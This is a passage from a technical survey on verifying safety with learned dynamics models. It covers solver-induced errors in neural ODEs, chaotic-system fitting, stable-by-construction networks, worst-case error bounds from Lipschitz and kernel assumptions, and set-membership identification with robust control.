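One of Lu and Tsai's test systems is a pendulum with very light friction, sampled every 0.1 time units. Small swings have λ ≈ −0.01 + 3.13i, so they decay by about 1 per cent per time unit. The formulas give the fitted model a growth rate of about +0.48 with implicit Euler and −0.50 with explicit Euler. Both models fit the samples exactly, because the solver's error at that step size cancels the error in f̂. A reachability tool encloses the exact flow of f̂, so the errors no longer cancel. Neural networks that Lu and Tsai trained on the full nonlinear pendulum erred in the same directions. The explicit Euler error is more dangerous for a safety proof, because the model comes to rest about fifty times faster than the real pendulum.

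They also recovered the diffusion coefficient of a simulated flow, whose true value is 0.01:

| Solver used in fitting | Learned value, step 0.01 | Learned value, step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 0.0299 | 0.0120 |
| Implicit Euler | −0.0100 | 0.0080 |
| Implicit midpoint | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

With a negative coefficient, concentrations sharpen instead of spreading out.

Lu and Tsai recommend the implicit midpoint rule, which preserves the sign of the growth rate for a linear mode. They warn that a smaller step or a higher-order explicit solver does not remove the problem in general, and they plot a pendulum model whose oscillations grow after a fit with the common fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. That method's linear effect is weak, though. For the pendulum above, it adds a growth rate of roughly 0.00007 at a step of 0.1 and outweighs the friction only once the step reaches about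 0.3. At fine steps, a more likely cause, which they also mention, is that a recorded trajectory determines f̂ only along its own path and leaves the Jacobian undetermined.

Their predator–prey experiment separates the two causes, solver error and missing data. In the true system, every initial state has its own closed orbit, but the team trained neural ODEs on samples from only one. With implicit Euler, the learned trajectories spiralled outwards, even when the samples were 0.01 apart. The midpoint rule removed this spurious growth, and the model reproduced the recorded orbit. However, trajectories that started elsewhere spiralled into that orbit, making it a false attractor, because the training data included no samples off it.

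The solver artefact is easy to detect. The engineer integrates the trained model again with a much finer step and recomputes the loss on the recordings. If the loss rises sharply, the original fit depended on solver error.

### Neural ODEs trained on chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences between trajectories grow exponentially, so no model can match a long recording. Researchers instead compare long-run statistics and Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small perturbations grow or shrink. A system has one exponent per dimension, and a chaotic system has at least one positive exponent.

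Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained neural ODEs on the Lorenz system with 10,000 points. The velocity error of one model averaged under 5 per cent on 8,000 test points, yet its long simulations did not reproduce the Lorenz attractor. It came close to the positive exponent, about 0.9, and got the negative one, about −14.5, wrong. The team then added the squared error of the Jacobian to the training loss:

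| Network | Error in exponents, plain loss | Error in exponents, with Jacobian term | Distance between long-run distributions, plain loss | Distance between long-run distributions, with Jacobian term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9.70 | 0.012 | 18.97 | 0.68 |
| Residual | 10.85 | 0.011 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Fourier neural operator | 22.16 | 0.051 | 10.54 | 1.31 |

Their explanation uses shadowing, a property of an idealised class of chaotic systems. In these systems, if a model's one-step map and its Jacobian are close to the true ones at every state, then every true trajectory has a model trajectory that starts from a slightly different initial state and stays near it for all time. A small average velocity error does not guarantee that the maps are close at every state or that their Jacobians are close.

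The Jacobian term needs the true Jacobian at every training point, which is not available for a physical plant. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, estimate the same information from recordings. They select recorded states in a ring around a given recorded state, leaving out the closest ones because noise obscures such small differences. They then penalise the model if its predicted cloud of neighbours stretches and shrinks differently from the recorded cloud. They compared this method with plain trajectory fitting and with DySLIM, which matches long-run distributions, on three simulated chaotic systems with 1, 5 and 10 per cent noise.

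At 1 per cent noise, plain fitting did about as well as the other methods on forecasts and long-run statistics, but it fell behind as noise increased. For the Lorenz system with 10 per cent noise, its learned velocities were moderately accurate over most of the attractor, but its Jacobians were "completely erroneous". Neighbourhood training had the smallest Jacobian errors in every setting, while DySLIM was slightly better on long-run statistics. The stability argument needs an η that holds at every state of D, not only on average over the attractor, and none of these results provides one.

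Plain fitting and DySLIM also had large velocity errors, relative to the true speed, near the origin of the Lorenz system, where trajectories switch between the attractor's two wings. The origin is an equilibrium, so the true speed near it is close to zero. By the two tests, a model can also lose a real equilibrium or gain a false one in this region.

### Attractors that the data never reached

Models in an earlier study had trouble at the same point. In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) simulated the spiking of neurons driven by three chaotic systems and trained models to recover the hidden dynamics. Neural ODEs with the correct number of dimensions recovered most equilibria and the motion around them well. But every model struggled with the central Lorenz equilibrium, which few trajectories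 approached, and all of them missed an equilibrium of the Rössler system that lay far from the data.

A model can also get an attractor wrong even when all the data are heading towards it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Need an Encoder-Decoder to Model Dynamical Systems on Networks?*, simulated heat spreading over a grid of 400 nodes, where every temperature converges to the average. They trained an existing neural model, NDCN, on 80 snapshots from the first 5 time units. It fitted the snapshots well, but its temperatures diverged after that period. The largest Lyapunov exponent was 9.36 in the model and −35.83 in the true system. They attribute the failure to NDCN's encoder, which turns each temperature into a longer vector, and their own model, which has no encoder, avoided it. Their case supports running a model well past the end of its training data as a simple check.

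No such check helps if the plant has an attractor whose basin contains no recordings. For example, the plant ẋ = x − x³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1. If all recordings start at positive x, they contain no information about f at negative x. A fitted model may have an equilibrium near −1, or it may send every negative state towards minus infinity, with the same training loss.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. They measure a model's error over all initial states, either by comparing how long the true and modelled trajectories spend in each region or by counting the initial states that lead to the wrong kind of long-run behaviour. If the model lacks one of the attractors, the error is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin, however well the model fits elsewhere. They also prove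 that flexible models without suitable built-in structure will generally fail to generalise to unobserved basins. Built-in knowledge can make up for the missing data. In the example, knowing that the plant behaves the same when x changes sign would determine the second equilibrium. Without such knowledge, the validity domain D has to end where the recorded basin ends.

### Models that are stable by construction

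Some researchers build stability into the network. They train an unconstrained network f̂₀ together with a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. A final layer then removes any motion that would make V fall too slowly:

f̂ = f̂₀ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·f̂₀ + αV)/‖∇V‖².

Taking the inner product with ∇V gives ∇V·f̂ ≤ −αV, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) along every trajectory of the model. This inequality holds for any weights, including the random ones before training, so it gives no information about the plant.

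Sochopoulos, Gienger and Vijayakumar (2024), in *Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs*, extend this design to several target states. They prove that every trajectory of the model approaches a small neighbourhood of the targets or another point where the gradient of V is zero. Their models learn motions from human demonstrations and then generate paths for a robot to follow. The designer chooses where the motion should end, so a guarantee about f̂ is appropriate. When f̂ instead predicts a plant's behaviour, the same layer imposes an assumption about the plant that may be false.

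Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, replace global stability with a weaker condition. Their layer forces

∇V·f̂ = −‖∇V‖ ω(x)(1 − V²),

where ω is a learned function that is positive except at the equilibrium. Where V is below 1 it decreases to 0, and where V is above 1 it increases. The region V < 1 is therefore exactly the model's region of attraction, the basin of its equilibrium. Training also penalises the model when recorded trajectories cross the boundary of this region.

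In tests on three simulated two-dimensional systems, the learned region classified 96.5 to 98.8 per cent of initial states correctly. Precision is the share of states inside the region that actually return to equilibrium. It was 100 and 99.3 per cent for two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator and 96.7 per cent for a power system with two machines, so about 3 in 100 states inside the power system's certified region never return. An older method that works from the true equations had no false positives, but its region was much too small for the power system, where it classified only 64.8 per cent of states correctly.

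Harting and colleagues also trained a globally stable model for comparison. For the Van der Pol systems, its trajectories crossed the true boundary and returned to equilibrium from states where the plant diverges. For the power system, it had a lower average trajectory error than their own model (0.075 against 0.162), although the plant is not globally stable. The plant's equations have a second equilibrium at an angle of π/3, which a globally stable model cannot have. By the second test, such a model can still fit closely if its trajectories move slowly near that point.

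With an error bound, an engineer can transfer part of the built-in certificate to the plant. Along a plant trajectory, V changes at a rate of at most

‖∇V‖ (ε − ω(x)(1 − V²)),

so it decreases wherever ω(x)(1 − V²) is greater than ε. At the boundary V = 1 the left side is zero, so any positive ε invalidates the certificate nearby. It also fails close to the equilibrium, where ω vanishes. The engineer can choose levels c₀ < c < 1 such that the condition holds wherever V lies between c₀ and c, and check that the region V ≤ c lies in D. A plant that starts in that region then reaches the smaller region V ≤ c₀ and stays there.

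## Worst-case error bounds from finite data and regularity assumptions

The tube around a predicted trajectory, the tests for false equilibria and the transfer of a stability certificate all require an error bound ε that holds on the whole validity domain D. When there is no formula for the plant, ε has to be derived from measurements, but measurements alone are not enough to establish a bound on all of D.

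### A bump between the samples

Suppose an engineer measures zero model error at points spaced h apart on a line. Between two neighbouring points, the error could still rise with slope L to a height of Lh/2 at the midpoint and fall back to zero without changing the data. Without a bound on L, this height can be arbitrarily large, so a finite dataset cannot bound the error, however well the network fits it.

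In a benchmark from *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the next state is a known linear function of the state and input, plus an unknown term exp(−x²) sin(10x). If x is sampled only at multiples of π/10, about 0.31 apart, the unknown term is zero at every sample. The linear function then fits the data perfectly, yet its error reaches 0.98 near x = 0.15. Someone who knew that the unknown term's slope could reach 10 would have seen that the samples were too sparse, because that slope allows errors up to 1.57 midway between them.

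Finite data alone cannot bound a model's worst-case error between samples. A bound also requires a regularity assumption, which limits how fast or how irregularly a function can vary. The simplest one is a bound on the function's Lipschitz constant.

### Coverage plus a Lipschitz constant

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use such a constant to turn the bump argument into an upper bound. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the model error f − f̂ on D. Take any state and input z in D, and let zᵢ be the nearest training point. By the triangle inequality,

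‖f(z) − f̂(z)‖ ≤ ‖[f(z) − f̂(z)] − [f(zᵢ) − f̂(zᵢ)]‖ + ‖f(zᵢ) − f̂(zᵢ)‖.

The first term on the right is at most L times the distance from z to zᵢ, and the second is the error measured at zᵢ. Let b be the largest distance from any point of D to the data, and let e be the largest training error. Then, everywhere on D,

‖f − f̂‖ ≤ ε = L·b + e.

In a one-dimensional example, Knuth and colleagues fit a straight line to a curved function on the interval from −1 to 2. The constants are L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, so

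ε = 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186.

More than half of this comes from e. More samples would reduce b, but the bound would stay above 0.116 until the engineer replaced the straight line with a better model.

Without further information, L·b + e is the tightest possible bound. If every measured error equals e in the same direction, the error could grow at rate L with distance from the data and reach L·b + e at the point furthest from the data.

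L is the Lipschitz constant of the model error. It can be much smaller than the plant's own Lipschitz constant if the network fits well, and larger if the network oscillates between data points. The sum of the Lipschitz constants of f and f̂ is a safe value for L. The network's weights give an upper bound on the constant of f̂, and physics may give one for f. But the sum ignores cancellation between the two functions, so it overestimates L most when the fit is good.

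Knuth and colleagues work in discrete time, where f and f̂ return the next state. The same derivation works for a neural ODE if the data include velocities. If each measurement may be off by up to E, the bound becomes L·b + e + E. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, 2025) use a bound of this kind when tuning a controller on a running plant. They suggest taking the Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation.

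### Estimating the constant from samples

When neither source is available, Knuth and colleagues estimate L with extreme-value statistics, the theory of how the largest of many random numbers behaves. They draw many random pairs of points from D, divide the change in model error between the two points by the distance between them, and keep the largest of these slopes. Repeating this gives a list of largest slopes. As the number of pairs in each batch grows, the suitably scaled maxima can converge to only three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end γ:

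P(largest slope ≤ w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ.

If the slopes follow this distribution, γ equals L. Knuth and colleagues fit α, β and γ to the list and apply a standard goodness-of-fit test. If the fit passes, they add a margin to the estimated γ. For a 97.5 per cent probability of overestimating L, the margin is 1.96 times the estimate's standard error.

That probability depends on several assumptions:

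- The plant must be deterministic. With noise, two runs from the same state and input can end differently, which makes the slope infinite.
- The samples must be independent, which successive states of one recording are not.
- The theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch, and a goodness-of-fit test can reject a bad fit but cannot establish a good one.

The method also needs Lipschitz constants for two parts of the network, which Knuth and colleagues estimate in the same way. The probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93 per cent.

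Their planner uses a trusted domain like that of Chou and colleagues, leaves out training points with unusually large errors, and keeps the plan at least ε away from the domain's edge and from obstacles. It also checks that, at each step, the controller can return the fitted model to the plan in one step. Deviations then do not accumulate, and the plant stays within ε of the plan. The check requires at least as many control inputs as states, which excludes many vehicles.

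Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation:

| System | Training points | Points for estimating L | ε | Worst deviation from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 in 70 runs |
| Quadrotor, 6 states and 6 inputs | 9 million | 1 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 in 100 runs |
| 7-joint arm, no obstacles | 2,475 | 275 | 0.111 | 0.038 in 25 runs |
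| 7-joint arm, reaching around a table | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.111 | 0.107 in 20 runs |

No run exceeded its bound. The quadrotor also flew 500 different plans past obstacles without a collision. A planner that ignored the error bound deviated by 10.6 on average with the quadrotor and drove the arm into the table. The bound for the quadrotor was more than ten times the worst deviation, while the arm near the table came within 4 per cent of its limit. These runs show only that the bound held at the states they visited, not that it holds throughout D.

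### Why an estimate of L is not an upper bound

L is the largest slope anywhere in D, so a slope computed from samples cannot exceed it. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) concludes that data can give a lower confidence bound on L, but not an upper one unless they include every possible input.

The extreme-value method assumes that the steepest slopes in the sample predict the steepest slope outside it. Suppose the error has a steep bump inside a cube one tenth as wide as the domain in each of 12 dimensions. The cube fills 10⁻¹² of the domain, so a million uniform random samples, as many as Knuth and colleagues used for the quadrotor, would all miss it with probability 0.999999. The fitted distribution, the goodness-of-fit test and the margin would almost certainly be the same as without the bump.

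CLEVER, a tool that applies extreme-value statistics to the gradients of neural networks, is known to fail in a similar way. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) inserts a staircase function with narrow ramps into a network. Nearly every random point lies on a flat step, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER underestimates the slope without warning.

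On ordinary networks the estimates are often good. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a validated method, which computes a proven bound from the network's weights. CLEVER's estimates were about 1 per cent lower on average. At one stage in the training of one network, however, CLEVER returned about 127, which the validated method showed was wrong. Its estimates at all other stages were below 4. This check can't be used for the plant's dynamics f, because a plant has no weights.

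More samples help slowly in high dimensions. For n uniform random samples in q dimensions, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) limits the probability that the estimate misses the true constant by more than δ to

3 exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)),

where κ depends on the dimension. With δ = 0.1, the factor δ^(2q−1) is 10⁻³ in 2 dimensions and 10⁻²³ in 12. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove lower limits on the number of samples the task needs, with and without noise. They also give a least-squares estimator that converges to the true constant as data accumulate, but convergence does not provide an upper bound after any particular number of samples.

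*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still recommends the extreme-value estimate for systems that learn while they operate, with the fitted γ as the constant L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) objects to estimating L in such settings when a single violation is unacceptable. Estimating L requires trying inputs on the plant, but the engineer needs L to know which inputs are safe to try.

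### Kernel bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits only how steep the error can be, and measurements constrain the error more tightly if it is also known to be smooth. For instance, if the error's second derivative along a line is at most K in magnitude, linear interpolation between readings h apart is off by at most Kh²/8, which shrinks faster than the Lipschitz bound Lh/2 as h decreases.

Kernel methods develop this idea into an error bound that needs a single number for smoothness. A kernel k(z, z′) measures the similarity of two points, for example exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 over a distance of about ℓ. Weighted sums g(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ), together with their limits, form a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm of such a sum is

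‖g‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)).

Large or rapidly varying functions have large norms. Assume that one component g of the model error lies in this space and that its norm is at most B.

With noise-free data, let s be the function of smallest norm that passes through the measured errors. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the standard bound, which with B in place of the unknown norm reads

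|g(z) − s(z)| ≤ P(z) √(B² − ‖s‖²).

The function P depends only on the kernel and the positions of the data. It is zero at each data point and grows with distance from the data. Suppose the only measurement is an error of zero at z = 0, and ℓ = 1. Then s = 0, and at z = 1 the value of P is √(1 − e⁻¹), or 0.795. The model error there is at most 0.16 if B = 0.2, and at most 1.59 if B = 2. With the same data, the bound is proportional to B.

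For noisy data, engineers use Gaussian-process regression, which returns a prediction μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z). The band μ(z) ± βσ(z) contains g at every z simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ).

R measures the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes, and K is the matrix of kernel values between the data points. The probability is over the noise only, because g is a fixed unknown function.

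Many implementations replace this β with a constant such as 2, and Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect. They generated 100 random functions on [−2, 2] with norm 10 and, for each, 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements at inputs from [0, 1]. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. They also ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for good controller settings while trying only those it considers safe. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With β computed from the correct formula and the true norm, it tried no unsafe settings.

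### The unknown norm B

In that last experiment, Fiedler and colleagues knew the true norm because they had constructed the function. In an application, the user has to supply B, and they found no way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge. Mathematicians can write the norm as an integral over a function's frequencies, or as a limit of computations on finer and finer grids. The integral shows that the norm penalises rapid oscillation, but it gives no way to get a value of B from a fact such as "the drag force is below 2 newtons". The grid computations approach the norm from below, so any finite grid can underestimate it.

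The bump argument reappears here. For noise-free data,

‖g‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g − s‖²,

and g − s is zero at every data point. The engineer can compute ‖s‖, but the second term belongs to a function that the measurements cannot detect. Its norm can have any size.

Work in 2026 has improved other parts of the bounds. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound for functions with several outputs and illustrates it on a problem inspired by quadrotor dynamics. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the full regression with a finite-dimensional approximation, but its bound still needs B for the unknown model error. According to *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026), finding a reliable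 B that is not too large "remains an open problem". One workaround it mentions is to multiply ‖s‖ by a safety factor above 1, but the data do not determine how large that factor should be.

Wenzel and colleagues propose a better-founded estimate. They compute ‖s‖ on finer and finer grids and extrapolate to a spacing of zero, using theorems that relate the rate of convergence to the smoothness of the function. A second algorithm is meant to give an upper limit on the norm. On one-dimensional test functions with known norms, its results were very close to the true values and fell below them only once, for sin(2πx) with the roughest kernel, where it returned 4.49873 instead of 4.49880. This shortfall confirms that the output is an estimate and not a bound. Wenzel and colleagues call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because they apply a limit theorem to finitely many points.

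The algorithms also need noise-free values on a dense grid, so for now they work only in low dimensions. Those conditions suit the demonstrated application, in which a faster function replaces a slow controller for a chemical reactor, because the controller is a program that can be evaluated exactly at any chosen state. They are harder to meet on a physical plant, where measurements are noisy and some states are dangerous to visit.

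Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, choose the norm bound B from noisy data with a probabilistic guarantee. They generate random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, compute their norms, and set B to one of the largest. If the unknown function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as these norms, B is large enough with probability 1 − γ, at a confidence of 1 − κ. For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, their condition requires only 64 random functions.

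The guarantee depends on the norm of the plant's dynamics following the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The plant's behaviour does not come from the engineer's random generator, so this has to be assumed, just as B was before. The engineer also chooses the range of the random functions' coefficients, and a wider range produces larger norms and a larger B. Tokmak and colleagues used the method successfully to tune a controller on a real inverted pendulum, but the unknown function there was the controller's performance score, not the pendulum's dynamics.

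### How many samples a small bound needs

Even if the engineer knows L, the data must come close to every point of D to make L·b small. Let D be a unit cube in d dimensions, and suppose every point must lie within 0.05 of a sample in the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any coordinate. Each sample then covers a small cube with sides of 0.1, so covering D takes at least 10^d samples, and a regular grid of 10^d samples is enough. In the Euclidean norm, which Knuth and colleagues use, the corners of a small cube lie further from its centre, so a regular grid needs more points.

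| Dimensions (states plus inputs) | Samples, maximum norm | Regular grid, Euclidean norm | Time for the maximum norm at 1,000 samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 225 | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10¹² | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 32 years |

Knuth and colleagues used 9 million training points for a 12-dimensional quadrotor, equivalent to a grid with fewer than four values per axis. The 2,475 points for the 14-dimensional arm are equivalent to fewer than two values per axis. The method still worked because D did not have to be a full cube. The arm's data lay close to a set of demonstrated movements, and the planner stayed near them.

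Knowing the plant's structure also reduces the number of measurements needed. In the simulated quadrotor's equations, the change of state is linear in the six inputs, and its coefficients depend on only three angles. An engineer who knew this could take ten values of each angle and test the six inputs separately at each combination, for a total of 6,000 noise-free measurements. The resulting guarantee would depend on the equations having that form.

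Even under the stronger assumption that f is itself a neural network of known size with bounded weights, any training algorithm would need a prohibitive number of samples to guarantee accuracy at every input (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022, *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*). *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) discusses the related hope that if a network with n parameters can approximate a function well, about n samples are enough to find a good approximation, which is false in the worst case.

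Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, extend the result to networks with the smooth activation function tanh. They again build bumps, networks that are almost zero outside a small region, this time by applying tanh repeatedly. For 15 inputs, 12 layers of width 45 and weights of at most 2, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.49 at every input, even with 10⁷¹ samples. The calculation assumes that the computer rounds values below 10⁻⁶⁹ to zero, a threshold far finer than any sensor's resolution. The theorem concerns the hardest network of that size. A real plant may be much easier to learn, but the data are not enough to tell whether it is.

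### Bounds on the average error

Learning theory does provide guarantees that need far fewer samples. Verma and Kumar (2025), in *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, prove one for neural ODEs whose right-hand side is a general nonlinear network. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + C/√n + 3M √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of independent training examples, M is an upper limit on the loss, and C is a constant that absorbs their bound on the complexity of the model. The theorem assumes that the network is Lipschitz in the state, that its weights change at a limited rate over time, and that the outcomes are bounded. C depends on a bound on the size of the solutions, which grows exponentially with the time horizon. The last term, however, does not depend on the dimension. For M = 1 and δ = 0.05 it falls to 0.05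 with about 6,600 examples, whether the system has 2 dimensions or 12.

Like the training loss, the expected loss is an average. It averages over the distribution that produced the training examples and compares final states, not velocities, so the theorem does not provide an ε.

A Lipschitz constant lets us bound the maximum model error from its average, but the bound loosens quickly as the dimension grows. Suppose the error is a cone at the centre of the unit cube, with height 0.5 and slope 1, and is zero elsewhere. In 2 dimensions its average over the cube is 0.13, so a test on a few hundred random points would reveal it. In 12 dimensions, a cone with the same height and slope has an average of 0.0000125.

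## Set-membership identification, robust control and conformant models

The bounds in the previous section limit the error of one fitted model. An older approach in control engineering keeps every model that the measurements do not rule out, and requires a proof to hold for all of them. If the real system is one of these models, the proof applies to it, even if we don't know which one it is.

### Keeping every model the data allow

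The approach began with state estimation. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, considered a linear system whose disturbances and sensor errors are unknown except for bounds on their size or energy. The estimate is then a set of possible states instead of a single one. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *Recursive state estimation for a set-membership description of uncertainty*, worked on the same problem. Engineers later applied the idea to the unknown parameters of a model, calling this set-membership or bounded-error identification.

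Suppose a plant obeys ẋ = ax with a unknown, and each velocity measurement is off by at most 0.1. If the measured velocity is 0.52 at x = 1, a must lie between 0.42 and 0.62. A second measurement of 1.10 at x = 2 narrows the range consistent with both readings to between 0.5 and 0.6.

Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, extended the method to functions whose formula is unknown. They assume only a limit L on the slope and a limit ν on the measurement noise. Each measured value yᵢ at a point xᵢ then confines the function to a cone that widens with distance from xᵢ, and the intersection of the cones gives an upper and a lower envelope:

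f_up(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + ν + L‖x − xᵢ‖),
f_low(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − ν − L‖x − xᵢ‖).

These are the tightest limits that follow from the data and the two assumptions. For example, suppose f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.5, measured without noise, and the slope of f is between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5, the first point allows values from −0.5 to 0.5 and the second allows values from 0 to 1, so f(0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].

If the values are velocities, some conclusions hold for every function between the envelopes. The lower envelope is x − 0.5 between x = 0.5 and x = 1, so every plant that agrees with the data and starts at 0.6 reaches 1 within ln 5, or about 1.6 time units. A plant that starts at 0.4 may move in either direction, because its velocity there lies between −0.1 and 0.4.

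The envelopes also give an error bound ε for any fitted model, equal to the model's largest distance from either envelope. For the line f̂(x) = 0.5x, the bound on [0, 1] is 0.375. The formula L·b + e from the previous section gives 0.75, because the model error f − f̂ can have a slope of −1.5 and the midpoint is 0.5 from the data. Milanese and Novara prefer the function halfway between the envelopes, which has the smallest guaranteed error, here 0.25.

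*On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data* (2020) builds similar intervals from a single trajectory, with separate ones for the plant's own motion and for the effect of its inputs. As with ε, the engineer still needs a flowpipe to turn these velocity limits into a tube. A good one-step fit does not remove this need because, as Milanese and Novara warn in *Model Quality in Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, models fitted to minimise prediction error can have unbounded error when they simulate the response to future inputs.

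### Controllers proved for a whole set

Robust control uses such a set to design a controller. The engineer chooses a nominal model, surrounds it with an uncertainty set, and proves that one controller works for every member. In the example above, the nominal value of a is 0.55 and the set is 0.55 ± 0.05. Feedback u = −kx changes the dynamics to ẋ = (a − k)x, so x decays to zero for every a in the set if k is greater than 0.6. A gain of 0.57 would stabilise the nominal model but not a plant with a = 0.6.

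The proof is only as good as the set, and the set may lack the right kind of model. A well-known counterexample from the 1980s, due to Rohrs and colleagues, showed the consequences for adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation. The nominal model is

ẏ = −y + 2u.

In the plant, the command u first passes through a fast lag, so ẏ = −y + 2v, where

v̈ + 30v̇ + 229v = 229u.

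The lag settles within a fraction of a time unit, so slow experiments hardly reveal it. Under feedback u = −ky, the nominal model is stable for every positive k and settles faster as k grows. With the lag, the characteristic polynomial is s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k, and the plant is unstable once k exceeds about 17.03. A proof for the nominal model does not keep an adaptive controller's gain below this limit. In the simulations of Rohrs and colleagues, sinusoidal commands or disturbances at about 16 radians per time unit made the gains drift until the loop became unstable.

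The lag has two states that the nominal model lacks, so adjusting the coefficients in ẏ = −y + 2u could not have put the plant in the set. Robust control handles this by limiting the relative error in the plant's response to sine waves of each frequency. For this lag, the relative error is 13 per cent at a frequency of 1 and 113 per cent at 16.1. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable for every stable error within the limit if, at every frequency, the limit times the nominal closed-loop gain is below 1. That gain is 2k/√(ω² + (1 + 2k)²) at frequency ω. With the limit set to the lag's actual relative error, this condition holds for every k up to 17, almost exactly where the loop with the real plant becomes unstable. The limit is hard to know at high frequencies, where engineers often have few measurements.

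### Testing an uncertainty set against data

If no member of an uncertainty set, under any allowed disturbance, could have produced a recording, then the plant is not in the set. Control engineers call this test model invalidation. Passing the test does not show that the plant is in the set, because the next experiment may contradict the set. In Rohrs's example, a set without the lag could pass any number of slow experiments.

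*Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) summarises a test of this kind for the two assumptions behind the envelopes. The assumptions pass if at least one function satisfies both limits and agrees with every measurement. In the two-point example, a slope limit of 0.4 fails because the values differ by 0.5 over a distance of 1. A limit of 0.6 passes, but the plant's slope may still be 1 between the points.

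*Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) uses the same condition to estimate the noise limit. Its estimate is the smallest ν that keeps the upper envelope above the lower one at every measured point, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. With a slope limit of 0.4, the two points would need a ν of at least 0.05. Like slopes estimated from samples, this minimum may be much smaller than the true limit.

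An assumed noise limit that is too small may leave no model that fits. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) points out that a single disturbance outside the limit can be enough, and the controller's optimisation problem then has no solution. The engineer notices that failure. It is worse if the set shrinks around the wrong models, because the error can go unnoticed. Suppose the true a in the earlier example is 0.55 and the second reading is 1.30 instead of 1.10, an error of twice the assumed limit. That reading leaves values from 0.6 to 0.7, and the two readings together leave 0.6 to 0.62, a narrow range that excludes the true value.

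### Matrix zonotopes

To prove a reachability property for every model in a set, an algorithm has to propagate the whole set of models. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) introduced a way to do this for discrete-time linear systems, and *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) developed it further. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding fixed vectors, called generators, to a centre point, with each vector multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A matrix zonotope is the same construction with matrices.

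The unknown plant is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), and the engineer supplies a zonotope Z that contains every possible noise value w(k). Write X₋ and U₋ for the matrices of recorded states and inputs, X₊ for the matrix of next states, and 𝒲 for the matrix zonotope of all allowed noise in the recordings. Then the set

ℳ = (X₊ − 𝒲) [X₋; U₋]†

contains every pair [A B] that agrees with the data, where † denotes the pseudoinverse. The recordings must vary in every state and input direction for this to work. Starting from the initial set, the algorithm repeats

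Rₖ₊₁ = ℳ (Rₖ × 𝒰ₖ) + Z,

where 𝒰ₖ is the set of allowed inputs at step k. If the noise bound is right, the plant is one of the models in ℳ, so Rₖ contains every state it can reach at step k.

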